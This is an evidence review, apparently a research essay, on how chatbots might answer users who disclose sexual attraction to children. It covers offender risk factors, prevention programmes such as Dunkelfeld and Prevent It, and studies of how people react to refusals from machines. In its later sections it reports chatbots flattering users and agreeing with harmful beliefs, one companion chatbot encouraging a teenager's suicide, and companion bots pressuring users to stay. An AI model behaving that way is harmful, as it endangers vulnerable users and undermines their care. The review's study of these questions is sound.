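Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2005), in *Characteristics of Persistent Sex Offenders*, combined 82 studies of 29,450 sexual offenders to find what distinguished those who reoffended. Over an average follow-up of five to six years, 13.7% were known to have committed another sexual offence. Jahnke and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Whitaker and colleagues, which compared people who had sexually abused children with other groups, including people who had not offended at all. Chronos and Jahnke combined 34 studies that compared, among people attracted to children, those who had offended with those who had not.

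The Hanson and Morton-Bourgon figures in the table are standardized differences between men who reoffended and men who did not. A value of 0 means no difference, 0.2 a small one, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Factor | Men who reoffended, compared with men who did not (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon) | Child abusers, compared with other groups (Whitaker and colleagues) | People attracted to children who had offended, compared with those who had not (Chronos and Jahnke) |
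|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | No difference (0.03) | Lonelier | No significant difference |
| Intimate adult relationships | More conflict with partners (0.36) | More problems | No significant difference in having a partner |
| Low self-esteem | No difference (0.04) | Lower self-esteem | No significant difference |
| General distress | No difference (0.02) | More emotional problems | No significant difference |

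People who have abused children seem to be lonelier and unhappier than people who have not, but the difference largely disappears when researchers compare only people who are attracted to children. One explanation is that the attraction causes much of the loneliness, through secrecy or the lack of a suitable partner, and separately makes offending more likely. Loneliness would then be common among abusers without having led to the abuse. Arrest and imprisonment could also make abusers lonelier.

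The result for loneliness among convicted men comes from six studies of 1,810 offenders. Its margin of error runs from −0.10 to 0.16, so a large average effect is unlikely. A 2010 review by Mann, Hanson and Thornton, also cited by Jahnke and colleagues, found a similar average of 0.09. One larger study in that review, with 799 offenders, found a difference of 0.35, so loneliness may matter more in some groups than in others.

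The evidence on relationships is more complicated because it covers two different things, conflict with a partner and having no partner. The figure for conflict rests on only four studies, and the results of studies on whether people attracted to children had a partner varied considerably. Chronos and Jahnke suggest that a lack of intimacy may matter more for men who want an adult partner, can't find one and turn to a child instead. These men have no lasting attraction to children to disclose, so the theory would not apply to most of the people this debate is about.

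Mann and colleagues found that low self-esteem predicted reoffending in British studies, with a difference of 0.67, but not in studies from North America and New Zealand, where the difference was −0.02. The British result is too large to ignore, but it is hard to see why low self-esteem would make reoffending more likely only in Britain. The discrepancy could come from differences in the offenders studied or in how researchers measured self-esteem.

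Of the four factors, general distress has the weakest evidence linking it to offending. But among people attracted to children, those who had offended reported more distress about the attraction itself than those who had not. Chronos and Jahnke point out that getting caught may have caused this distress.

Other factors were more strongly linked to offending. Among convicted men, sexual preoccupation (0.39) and general problems with self-control (0.37) predicted another sexual offence. Among people attracted to children, those who had offended had more beliefs that excuse abuse, less control over sexual impulses and more contact with children. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon conclude that the typical man who reoffends "is not upset or lonely" but leads an unstable, antisocial life and dwells on deviant sexual themes.

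These results suggest that what a chatbot says to a user matters more for children's safety than how comforting it is. A kind reply that only eases his loneliness is unlikely to do much to prevent abuse, because loneliness has little connection to offending. A reply that rejects an excuse for abuse, or asks whether he will be alone with a child this weekend, would address factors more closely linked to offending. A reply could do both and still be courteous.

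Distress might still matter in the short term. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon note some evidence that sexual offenders are more likely than other people to respond to stress with sexual fantasies or acts, so a bad day could briefly raise the risk of offending. A questionnaire about how lonely someone generally feels would not detect this. A refusal on such a day could in principle do harm that does not show up in the averages, but so could other stresses, such as a quarrel or a bill, and the researchers did not study refusals.

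### What the comparisons cannot show

A difference between people who have offended and people who haven't may be a result of the offence. For example, Chronos and Jahnke found that people who had offended were more likely to have been in therapy. Many probably went, or had to go, because of what they had done. Loneliness, shame and fear of discovery could also result from an offence.

The same doubt applies to the finding that people who had offended reported more stigma than those who had not. The seemingly large difference (0.61 on a scale similar to the one above) is no longer statistically significant when one study with an extreme result is removed.

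Isolation and offending could also share a cause. People who had offended were more likely to have suffered sexual abuse or other serious harm in childhood, which might make an adult both more isolated and more likely to offend. If so, relieving the isolation would not remove the effect of that harm on offending.

Studies of reoffending avoid some of these problems because they measure loneliness first and then track who reoffends. But they include only men who have already offended, mostly men leaving an institution, and only 7 of the 82 studies were confined to men who had abused children. Poor family backgrounds and emotional problems are common among sexual offenders but do little to predict which of them will reoffend. Similarly, loneliness could contribute to a first offence without affecting the risk of another.

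The comparison by Chronos and Jahnke covers people more like those who might write to a chatbot, but its evidence is weaker. Most of the factors it covers rest on fewer than five studies. Only 17% of the studies used representative samples, and 37% accounted for other possible explanations. Most participants who had not offended came from online surveys, where researchers could not check whether that was true. Finding no difference in data like these is a reason to doubt a strong effect, but it doesn't prove that there is no effect.

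The surveys about stigma are even less direct evidence. They measure beliefs, self-control or suppressed thoughts as substitutes for offences, partly because asking about crimes is difficult. Jahnke and colleagues warn that even anonymous participants may fear that someone will hack the server or that police will request the data. They suggest asking people what they would do if they were certain to escape prosecution, or letting chance partly determine each answer, so that no single answer incriminates anyone but researchers can still estimate the group's rate of offending.

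A better test would follow people who have the attraction but have never offended, record how others respond when they disclose it, and compare what happens over several years. Chronos and Jahnke, who last searched the databases in December 2024, found mainly studies carried out at a single point in time and called for longitudinal research. They also found little evidence linking the proposed steps between stigma and abuse (poor mental health, poor social functioning and unwillingness to seek treatment) to a higher risk of offending. They reached this conclusion even though both have argued for reducing stigma and Jahnke helped to devise the framework.

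On current evidence, a company has little reason to believe that refusing a user makes him more likely to offend by making him lonelier or more ashamed. If treatment prevents offences, a refusal could still raise that risk by keeping him from getting it.

### Distress and suicidal thoughts

There is much stronger evidence that many people with this attraction are suffering. Konrad and colleagues found clinically significant distress in 60 (71%) of the 84 men attracted to children who completed a questionnaire on psychological symptoms at the Berlin project. The men's average score was 1.02, compared with 0.28 for men in the general population and 1.20 for male psychiatric outpatients in the United States.

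Distress among the men who contacted the project may have been higher than the study found, because it excluded anyone who needed urgent treatment for conditions such as severe depression or suicidality. On the other hand, people approach a clinic because something is wrong, and most of the men in the larger Berlin group had recently offended, so guilt or fear of arrest may explain some of the distress. But the 104 men in the forum survey had similar levels of symptoms, although they were not recruited through a clinic and 73% had never been convicted of a sexual crime against a child.

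Suicidal thoughts appear repeatedly in the research. Stelzmann and colleagues cite work linking stigma-related stress to suicidal ideation, but describe the effect of that stress on offending as indirect and partly assumed. In several studies reviewed by Chronos and colleagues, people gave suicidality, depression and anxiety among their reasons for wanting treatment. One of the three men Dymond and Duff interviewed had thought about suicide and misused drugs or alcohol. He had seen the media describe abusers as monsters and assumed he must be a monster too because he had the same attraction.

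These studies do not establish how common suicidal thoughts are in this group, but they suggest that people who have not offended have them too. Chronos and Jahnke found no significant difference in suicidality between people who had offended and people who had not. People recruited outside clinics and prisons mostly wanted help with their mental health, while people in treatment or prison more often wanted help to avoid offending, or were under pressure from relatives or the courts.

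The welfare claim is therefore better supported than the strong claim, although the research does not show that one refusal adds to anyone's distress. If a user writes that he is attracted to children and no longer wants to live, a bare refusal does not give him a crisis line number when he may need one.

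## Does the help on offer prevent abuse?

A referral protects children only if the service changes what people do. If it doesn't, withholding the referral does children little harm, and the weaker claim about refusal becomes much less persuasive. No study has yet shown that treating people who come forward voluntarily reduces the sexual abuse of children. The best evidence of any effect on offending comes from one randomized trial, in which people who used CSAM reported a small drop in the time they spent viewing it.

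Research on convicted men does not settle whether treatment prevents abuse. According to *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy* (2024), treatment generally seems to reduce sexual reoffending, but there is no firm evidence that psychological treatment does so among men who have abused children.

A programme might stop clients from abusing children, reduce their CSAM use, change characteristics linked to offending (known as dynamic risk factors) or improve their wellbeing. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, a man can agree with fewer excuses for abuse after therapy and still view CSAM every week. Nearly all the evidence comes from clients' own reports, because services that promise anonymity can't look up criminal records.

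### Germany's Dunkelfeld programme

Prevention Project Dunkelfeld opened in Berlin in 2005 and later grew into the Kein Täter werden network. "Dunkelfeld" means "dark field", the German term for offences that never reach the authorities. The project advertised for people who were attracted to children, wanted help and were not under investigation. German law makes this possible because a therapist who reports a client's past abuse breaches confidentiality.

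Groups of six to ten men met for three hours a week over about a year. Therapists taught the men to recognize risky situations, question excuses for abuse and cope with stress without turning to sex. They did not try to change the attraction. Some men also took medication to reduce their sexual urges.

Beier, Grundmann and colleagues evaluated the programme's early years in *The German Dunkelfeld Project* (2015). Their own hospital, Charité in Berlin, runs the programme. The researchers had planned a randomized trial but abandoned it, partly because they feared that men would drop out or come to harm while waiting. Instead, they compared 53 men who had finished treatment with 22 who had spent about a year on the waiting list. The two groups differed from the start; for example, the treated men were five years older on average. The comparison also left out 38 men who had dropped out of treatment.

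After therapy, the men reported fewer beliefs that excuse abuse, less loneliness, less sexual preoccupation and more confidence in controlling their urges, but their self-esteem fell. Men still waiting for therapy did not change. Men who had both committed abuse and used CSAM improved on the most measures, perhaps because the therapists had adapted their manual from programmes for convicted offenders. Men who had never offended showed no significant change on any measure. The study included few such men, so it could easily have missed a real benefit, but they are the clients most like a chatbot user who discloses an attraction and no offence.

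The results for behaviour were worse. The treated men reported these offences during therapy:

| History before therapy | Sexually abused a child during therapy | Used CSAM during therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Had committed this type of offence | 5 of 25 (20%) | 29 of 32 (91%) |
| Had never committed this type of offence | 0 of 28 | 5 of 21 (24%) |

Abuse here includes offences without physical contact, such as showing pornography to a child. The waiting men also reported offences, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But the study was far too small to show whether the help prevents abuse. Researchers would need about 200 men with a history of abuse in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat abuse from 20% to 10%.

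The claim that therapy improved risk factors also rests on a weak comparison. Beier and colleagues found a significant change in the treated group but not in the waiting group. However, a change of the same size may be significant among 53 treated men and not among 22 waiting. In 2019, Mokros and Banse reanalysed the results by comparing the changes in the two groups directly. They found no significant difference, although the average effect pointed to a small benefit, according to *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* (2026). The data are therefore compatible with a small improvement in risk factors or with none.

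### Clients who began using CSAM

Because five men reported using CSAM for the first time, Beier and colleagues take seriously the possibility that therapy did harm. Men who had never used CSAM shared a group with men who had, and may have learned from them how to find it. The manual told therapists what to do if a client threatened to abuse a child but gave no systematic plan for CSAM, which may have implied that viewing it was more acceptable. Another possible explanation is that therapy made the men more realistic about their own behaviour and so more willing to report it.

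The programme has since introduced separate groups for different types of offence and added work on giving up CSAM. Nobody knows how many of the 21 men would have started using CSAM without therapy.

When a chatbot refers someone to a service, the possibility that the service does harm matters more than the lack of proven benefit. Naming a service takes one sentence, so if the service were harmless, even a small chance of preventing abuse would justify the referral. Some of the suspected harm is specific to mixed groups, and a helpline or individual therapist would not expose a client to it.

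### The follow-up and the dispute about harm

In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Beier, Nentzl and colleagues (2024) interviewed 56 men one to eleven years after treatment. Of the 26 who had abused a child before, two (7.7%) had done so again. One was taking testosterone-lowering medication at the time, and the other had hidden from the programme that he was on probation for abuse. None of the 30 men without a history of abuse reported any, though with so few men the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

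Most of the men who had used CSAM before therapy (89%) used it again, but often less severe material:

| Measure | Before therapy | After therapy | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who used CSAM | 46 of 56 (82%) | 35 (63%) | 42 (75%) |
| Men known to have used material in the two most severe categories | 34 (61%) | 17 (30%) | 18 (32%) |
| Beliefs that excuse abuse, average score (38–152) | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.0 |
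| Beliefs that excuse CSAM use, average score (28–112) | 50.1 | 42.9 | 43.7 |

The follow-up lasted six years on average, so the men had more time to relapse than during therapy. The lasting change in their beliefs about CSAM is encouraging, but most of them still used CSAM. The researchers measured quality of life only at follow-up, when it was below the average for German men, so they can't tell whether therapy had improved it. One man said therapy and medication had made him happy for the first time, although he had relapsed several times after stopping the medication.

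The psychologist Andrej König criticises both the follow-up and the treatment in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach* (2025). More than half of the men who completed treatment were not in the follow-up. Men who stop cooperating with treatment are more likely to reoffend, so the missing men may have done worse. König also cites evidence that risk-focused treatment can increase sexual reoffending among low-risk offenders, and notes that standard risk assessments rate the programme's clients as low to medium risk. On this view, therapy might help to explain why 48 of the 56 men reported continued or first-time offences.

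Beier and colleagues already answered an earlier version of this criticism. They argue that the risk assessments may not work for men unknown to the police, because the scores didn't predict which clients would report new offences. They add that the men's lasting attraction to children could explain the relapses just as well as harmful treatment could. They also think the men admitted more because they trusted the promise of confidentiality. But they concede that they can't rule out harm without a control group.

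König wants future evaluations to use criminal records, which clients can't distort, but these records miss most offences. A presentation published by the Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime prevention congress, cites an estimate that only 3% of relapses by convicted CSAM users come to the attention of the justice system. A programme could therefore look successful in criminal records while most of its clients went on offending. A good evaluation would need a randomized comparison that uses both criminal records and clients' own reports.

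Chemnitz University of Technology was due to finish an external evaluation of the network, including a randomized trial, by the end of 2025, but no results appear to have been published. Among 165 clients in another German study, cited by Beier and colleagues, 14% relapsed into abuse and 39% into CSAM use. *Prevention of Sexual Child Abuse*, a study of a similar German programme, found that 6 of 19 men reported new CSAM offences and none reported new abuse over an average of 2.4 years. These results add little because neither shows what would have happened without treatment.

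### Prevent It and the one placebo-controlled trial

The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial, reported in *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy on use of child sexual abuse material* (Lätth, Landgren and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 160 anonymous CSAM users, mainly from forums on the darknet, a part of the internet that people reach through anonymizing software. They randomly assigned half to Prevent It, an eight-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy with support from a therapist, and half to a psychological placebo. Participants did not know which they had received. The placebo comparison matters because people may improve, or say they have, simply because someone is paying attention to them.

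The main outcome was the time participants said they had spent viewing CSAM in the past week. It fell more in the Prevent It group than in the placebo group, with a standardized difference of 0.18 at the end of the course and 0.20 a month later. These effects are small. If the results followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the Prevent It group would have done better than one from the placebo group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the therapy had no effect. The severity of the material also fell.

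*Engagement in a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* reports groups of 76 and 78, so the comparison left out only six of the 160 people. The dropout rate may be higher, because the analysis can include people who did not finish the course.

The trial shows that remote, anonymous help can do some good, but it did not test whether Prevent It reduces sexual abuse. Its findings also have little bearing on people who have never used CSAM, since they have no viewing time to reduce. Karolinska Institutet (2022), where researchers developed the programme, announced eight-country tests of updated versions for adults troubled by sexual urges involving children. That description fits many people who might disclose to a chatbot. But *A Feasibility Study*, which reviewed existing programmes in 2026, described only the original trial.

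### Talking to a therapist by text

An anonymous text conversation with a therapist is the closest human equivalent to a supportive conversation with a chatbot. Charité offers one through Troubled Desire, its self-help platform for people attracted to children, which also provides questionnaires and exercises in seven languages. *Web-Based Initiatives to Prevent Sexual Offense Perpetration*, a 2024 review, found no published data on whether the platform works.

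Charité and its partners tested the chat in a trial called STOP-CSAM. They planned to recruit 630 adults who had used CSAM in the past two weeks and randomly assign them to start chatting at once or after four weeks. Each person would have four to six one-hour sessions. Charité's *Preventing desire from becoming a criminal offence* (2025) reports that 5,029 people opened the application form but only 180 took part, and about half of those left early. Those who stayed reported spending half as much time on CSAM, on average, and viewing less severe material.

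This sounds like a much larger effect than Prevent It's, but the announcement gives no figures for the waiting list, which the trial was designed to use as its comparison. People may sign up when their use is at its worst and cut back later without help. Those who left may also have been the ones who weren't improving. If they started out viewing as much as the others and did not change, the average reduction across all participants would be about a quarter instead of a half.

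Klaus Beier, who led the project, said that less use means fewer crimes and less harm to children. A real reduction would therefore be valuable in itself. The trial was not designed to test whether the chats also prevent participants from abusing children, because it excluded anyone who had ever abused a child.

A follow-up trial, Charité's *Troubled Desire & Therapeutic Chat for Reduction of CSAM Use*, began in April 2025 with a planned sample of 180. Participants receive the therapist chat, the self-help exercises or both, or are put on a waiting list. No results are available yet, but if the trial recruits enough people, it could show whether chatting with a therapist adds anything to good written exercises. That would be directly relevant to whether a chatbot should continue the conversation or only point to a self-help site.

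Charité also runs a chat study in India, where the law requires everyone to report suspected sexual offences against children. Because the therapists don't know who the participants are, a report can't identify anyone. *Perpetrator-focused prevention of sexual child abuse and the use of abuse images*, the information sheet for participants, warns that the researchers will end the sessions and file an anonymous report if someone discloses having abused a child or being at risk of doing so. They then offer the person the self-help exercises or a referral to paid video therapy. So even a service built for this group ends some conversations over what someone discloses, but it warns people beforehand and offers them other help.

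### Stop It Now's phone line and live chat

The reThink chatbot recommended a service called Stop It Now. Salter and colleagues point out that the service's users are anonymous, which has made it hard to show that it prevents abuse. Evaluators have mostly studied who uses it and what they talk about.

In the UK, *First Evaluation of a Novel Live-Chat Service for Preventing Child Sexual Abuse* compared people who used only the new live chat in its first three months, in late 2020, with people who had used only the phone line two years earlier. Among those worried about their own behaviour, 49% of chat users reported that the police were already involved, compared with 82% of callers. Age explained most of this difference, because chat users were younger and younger people were less likely to have had contact with the police. Text may therefore reach people earlier, which is encouraging for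 referrals from a chatbot.

However, 88 of the 105 people who used only the chat used it just once. The researchers read a sample of these single conversations and found signs of distress and need, but little evidence that people were working with the staff member towards change. A staff member ended one chat because the user would not engage and kept demanding to be registered as a non-offending pedophile. People who came back on other days sometimes returned to ideas from earlier chats, which suggests that some continuing work is possible. The evaluation did not measure offending, risk factors or changes in wellbeing.

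The Australian service has reported better, though preliminary, results. McKibbin and Kuruppu (2023), who helped to start the service, write in *Researchers started a service for people worried about their sexual thoughts* that early findings from a University of Melbourne evaluation suggest it reduces risk factors and strengthens protective ones. Their article gives no figures for these effects. In its first year, the service received more than 200 calls and chats, but funding limited the phone line to 14 hours a week. Abuse survivors whom the researchers consulted supported the service on certain conditions, including prominent public messages that abuse is illegal and wrong.

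### Treatment where therapists must report abuse

The Dunkelfeld approach depends on confidentiality that many countries don't allow. *A Feasibility Study* examined Talking for Change, a Canadian programme whose therapists know their clients' names and must report when a child is being abused or, in many provinces, is at risk. Fear of being reported didn't keep everyone away. Between August 2021 and September 2024, 162 people were referred to the programme, most of whom referred themselves, and monthly referrals more than tripled. Of the 58 who entered treatment, 45 finished. The figures can't show how many other people stayed away because of the reporting law.

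Therapists seldom had to make a report when a client disclosed an offence. This was usually because the victim was now an adult and no child was at risk, the authorities had already investigated, or there was too little information. Clients' past use of CSAM typically didn't require a report either. A chatbot could tell a frightened user this, if it made clear that reporting rules vary from place to place.

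Of the 40 clients who joined the evaluation, 27 had deliberately looked for CSAM, which in Canada includes drawings and written material, and four said they had abused a child without being caught. Others may have kept quiet about abuse because of the reporting law. Many clients were depressed or anxious. The researchers wanted to know whether the programme could recruit and keep clients, so they did not test whether it reduced offending or improved mental health.

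Twelve clients described the group sessions in interviews. Several valued being accepted by people who also held them responsible for their behaviour, and one said it was a turning point when the therapists challenged his risky behaviour online. Others complained about the wait for treatment. One said that "not everybody is willing to stay in line", and that people can hate themselves enough while waiting to be a danger to themselves. A chatbot that recommends treatment should therefore warn the user that there may be a wait and name a helpline or crisis service he can contact until treatment begins.

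## Does what holds for clinicians hold for chatbots?

The argument against refusing applies findings about therapists to chatbots. A chatbot differs from a therapist in how its replies feel to the user, how easily the user can try again, what it can find out and who may read the conversation. Some of these differences weaken the argument and others strengthen it.

### Does a machine's refusal feel like rejection?

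People can feel left out by a computer. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Zadro and colleagues in which participants played catch on a screen with two other characters. When the others stopped throwing them the ball, participants felt angry and reported lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging. This happened even when they knew that a computer was following a script.

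Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder (2022), in *Social pain by non-social agents*, also found in four studies with 1,048 participants that exclusion by a computer threatened people's basic needs about as much as exclusion by a human, both immediately and after they had time to reflect. Participants punished the computer much as they punished people. The tendency to treat machines as human helped explain the similarity.

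Experiments on more realistic refusals have mixed results. In *No Appointment, No Mercy*, Arlinghaus, Jagemann and colleagues (2025) had 180 people ask for a medical appointment. A denial threatened self-esteem, with no significant difference between denials from an AI system and from a medical assistant. But each of the four groups had only about 45 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

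Job applicants coped differently with rejection by a human than with rejection by an algorithm, according to Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026), although their immediate emotions did not differ significantly. Those rejected by a human brooded more (a standardized difference of 0.51) and blamed themselves more (0.46). They tended to conclude that they were worse than other candidates, while those rejected by an algorithm more often assumed that they were better suited to a different task.

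That difference matters because the argument against refusal depends on what the user concludes afterward. If a man decides he was right to keep quiet, that is a conclusion about himself and other people, and he may be less likely to draw it from software. However, a job applicant can blame an algorithm's criteria, while a man whose chatbot declines to talk just after he discloses his attraction has little to blame except what he disclosed.

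The closest evidence from real conversations comes from *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), which reports interviews with 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most said that safety measures, such as a scripted warning or advice to see a professional, had disrupted a conversation, and some took this as rejection. An 18-year-old said that "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". A 25-year-old began to avoid similar topics after the system flagged a message, which is the kind of silence the argument predicts. But most interviewees were keen users, and none of the reported experiences involved attraction to children.

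Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue that a sudden refusal, especially after a long and emotional exchange, can cause shame and discourage people from seeking help later. They describe their paper as a conceptual framework and call for research to test it. Much of their evidence about how users feel comes from the same 19 interviews, so the paper adds little independent support.

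A chatbot's refusal can therefore hurt people and lead some of them to stop talking about their attraction. It probably has less lasting effect than a therapist's refusal, though nobody has compared the two after a disclosure of this kind.

### Why people confide in machines

Many people find it easier to tell something shameful to a machine than to a person. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs (2025)*, a paper on conversational software, cites an experiment in which people disclosed shame more readily to a voice without a body than to a human interviewer. Lucas and colleagues, cited in *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, found that service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard post-deployment assessment.

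Some people use chatbots for this reason even when human help is available. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care (2026)* felt "no shame or judgment" with the chatbot but could not help feeling judged by a real person, even when that person was not judging. *A Conditional Companion (2026)*, an interview study of people with mental health disorders, quotes someone who had withheld information from a therapist.

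Many people do not share this preference for chatbots. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys (2025)*, researchers asked participants whether there was anything they would rather tell a chatbot than a human. Fourteen found the chatbot easier, six preferred a human and 44 saw no great difference. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* quotes a woman who "felt like a loser" for confiding in something that is not sentient. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* cites research suggesting that distrust of software may outweigh its advantages when the stakes are high, as in health care.

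These findings support the claim that a disclosure to a chatbot may be a rare chance to help, because some users would never have said it to a person. They also complicate the argument, since a man who confides in a chatbot because it can't judge him has less reason to take its refusal as a judgement. He could still feel judged if he starts by thinking of it as a tool and comes to treat it as a listener, as some of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed did. In that case, a refusal in the first reply should hurt less than the same refusal an hour later.

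Telling a chatbot also doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell a person. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* warns against taking people's willingness to confide in AI as a sign that stigma has fallen, since a person may disclose to a chatbot and still conceal the same thing from everyone else. But a 60-year-old man interviewed by Siddals and colleagues said that using a chatbot had helped him start therapy and feel more comfortable speaking to a therapist.

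### How people rate different refusals

The wording of a refusal changes how people react to it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight replies from chatbots, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Every question looked harmless, but the researchers assigned a motive to go with it. A participant who asked how vaccines work, for example, might be playing a medical student or someone writing a speech full of false claims about vaccines. The replies used five strategies:

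- Direct refusal declined in a few words.
- Explanation declined and gave a reason.
- Redirection declined and offered related information on a safer topic.
- Partial compliance gave general information without actionable details, and never said that it was holding anything back.
- Full compliance answered the question.

Partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing a malicious role. Those in malicious roles also reacted worse to a refusal than those in benign roles. Users can like a reply because it helps them do harm, so these ratings don't measure safety.

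The participants also rated how "disturbed" they felt, meaning bothered, hurt or distressed. This rating is more relevant to the argument against refusal than satisfaction is. The factors that Zheng and colleagues measured, such as the assigned motive and whether the reply matched expectations, explained 78% of the variation in satisfaction and 45% of the variation in frustration, but only 13% of the variation in disturbance. How far participants thought the chatbot had complied explained less than 1% of the variation in disturbance. This suggests that refusals frustrate people more than they hurt them. But the participants were playing a role in a single exchange and had revealed nothing about themselves, so they had little to feel ashamed of.

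Partial compliance is also a poor model for answering a disclosure. A man who only says that he is attracted to children hasn't asked for anything that a chatbot could partly provide. He also needs to know what the chatbot will and won't discuss, and a vague reply that hides its limits could leave him unsure whether he can continue. Partial compliance is more useful as an example of how a reply can discuss a subject in general terms and still withhold anything dangerous.

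Developers may have to train their models to use partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models from 2025 or earlier seldom used it. The software that scores replies during training often ranked it last, and some of these systems ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious.

### What a therapist can do that a chatbot can't

A client whom a therapist turns away has to find another therapist, perhaps wait and pay again, and repeat the disclosure to a stranger. A chatbot user can rephrase the message in seconds or open a rival product. This weakens the argument, because one refusal does little to keep a user from getting help. But the option to retry helps only those who use it. One woman whom Siddals and colleagues interviewed told a chatbot that a crisis line had not helped her, and it kept referring her back to professionals until she pleaded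 with it to continue. The 25-year-old who began to avoid certain topics could also have persisted but did not. A user who wants approval can also keep asking until some chatbot agrees with him.

Therapists learn about a client over several meetings, and can ask about his history, his access to children and earlier offences. A chatbot usually has only what the user types. This weakens the case for a long supportive conversation, since the chatbot may reassure someone whose risk it has badly misjudged. It also makes a chatbot's refusal less of a judgment on the person than a therapist's. A therapist who turns a man away after an hour has formed a view of him, while a chatbot that refuses after one sentence has responded to little more than his words. The chatbot could easily explain this when it refuses, which might soften the refusal.

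The argument gets some support from the fact that chatbots don't normally follow up with users. A therapist who has handled a session badly can raise it the following week, or contact a client who doesn't come back. A chatbot normally waits for the user to write, so if a refusal drives him away, nobody finds out or puts it right. The lack of follow-up also makes good conversations less useful. A man interviewed by Siddals and colleagues complained that the chatbot suggested things to try but never checked whether he had done them.

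The comparison with a clinician's duty of care mostly weakens the argument. Ni and Yang explain that ending therapy suddenly and without a transition counts as abandonment, which professional ethics forbid. That duty applies within a relationship that has agreed goals, informed consent and professional accountability, and they accept that a conversation with a chatbot has none of these. A company whose chatbot declines to discuss the attraction in its first reply has not abandoned anyone in this sense. Its conduct is harder to defend if the chatbot lets a user confide for weeks and then cuts him off, so a chatbot that will set a limit should do so early.

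One therapist's refusal affects one client, and the next therapist may decide differently, but a company's rule for its chatbot can affect everyone who sends a similar message. This strengthens the claim that a better reply would prevent some offences, because even a tiny benefit per user could add up. The harm would also add up if a supportive chatbot tends to agree too readily or discourages people from seeing a therapist.

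### Agreement, dependence and missed referrals

Clinicians train for years to avoid mistakes that chatbots readily make. One is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study by Harini Suresh of Brown University and colleagues. They instructed language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, to use a common therapy technique and gave them messages from real people's earlier chats. Licensed psychologists who read the results found that some chatbots agreed too much with harmful beliefs and others rejected a person who was already lonely. One chatbot reinforced a client's unhealthy ideas about their father.

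A company can't fix both faults just by making its chatbot warmer or colder. With a user attracted to children, over-agreement is the more dangerous fault, because beliefs that excuse abuse are among the factors most clearly linked to offending. A man interviewed by Siddals and colleagues said his chatbot never challenged him and "would relentlessly support you and take your side". But chatbots can challenge a user when it matters. Another participant's chatbot told her she had become cynical, which shocked her and then helped. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

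Dependence is harder to notice, because the user may enjoy the conversations that are harming him. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. According to 404 Media, a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in March 2025 linked heavier daily use to more loneliness and dependence, though lonely people may also use chatbots more. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned students to text a supportive chatbot, text an unfamiliar student or write a one-sentence daily journal. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC Psychology) reports that texting the other student eased loneliness more than texting the chatbot.

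Loneliness alone seems to have little connection with offending, so these results bear mainly on the user's welfare. The risk to children would come from a man who talks to a chatbot every night and never contacts a service that could help him control his behaviour. A therapist plans for treatment to end, but a chatbot company may profit when the user stays. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions (2025)* examined messages that pressed people to stay when they tried to leave a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. Many participants kept replying out of politeness, although most had shown that they meant to leave. A company that offers supportive conversations about attraction to children would have to keep such techniques out of them.

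Chatbots also miss chances to refer people. In the other study that Science News describes, the pediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues held 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots while posing as teenagers dealing with self-harm, sexual assault, or drug or alcohol problems. General-purpose chatbots failed to suggest a suitable service, such as a helpline, in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots did worse, and one responded to a supposedly suicidal teenager by encouraging suicide. The researchers did not test clinicians on the same cases. Clinicians also miss chances to refer people, so the study can't show how much worse the chatbots were.

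Chatbots sometimes respond to the wrong need. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2025 study, a social worker told the mental health chatbot Wysa that she was being abused, and it offered her a breathing-space grounding exercise. The CAREBench results suggest that even the best newer models still struggle when a young user relies on them as a therapist.

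General-purpose chatbots do better when they only have to supply facts. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 papers on chatbots and partner or sexual violence. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini appeared to give accurate, evidence-based answers. Most of the specialized tools served survivors after the violence, and few aimed to prevent it. The review excluded studies that dealt only with childhood sexual abuse. Still, it gives some reason to trust a chatbot to explain what a helpline does, which is much easier than judging whether the user is about to hurt someone.

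### When ChatGPT sends survivors to a charity

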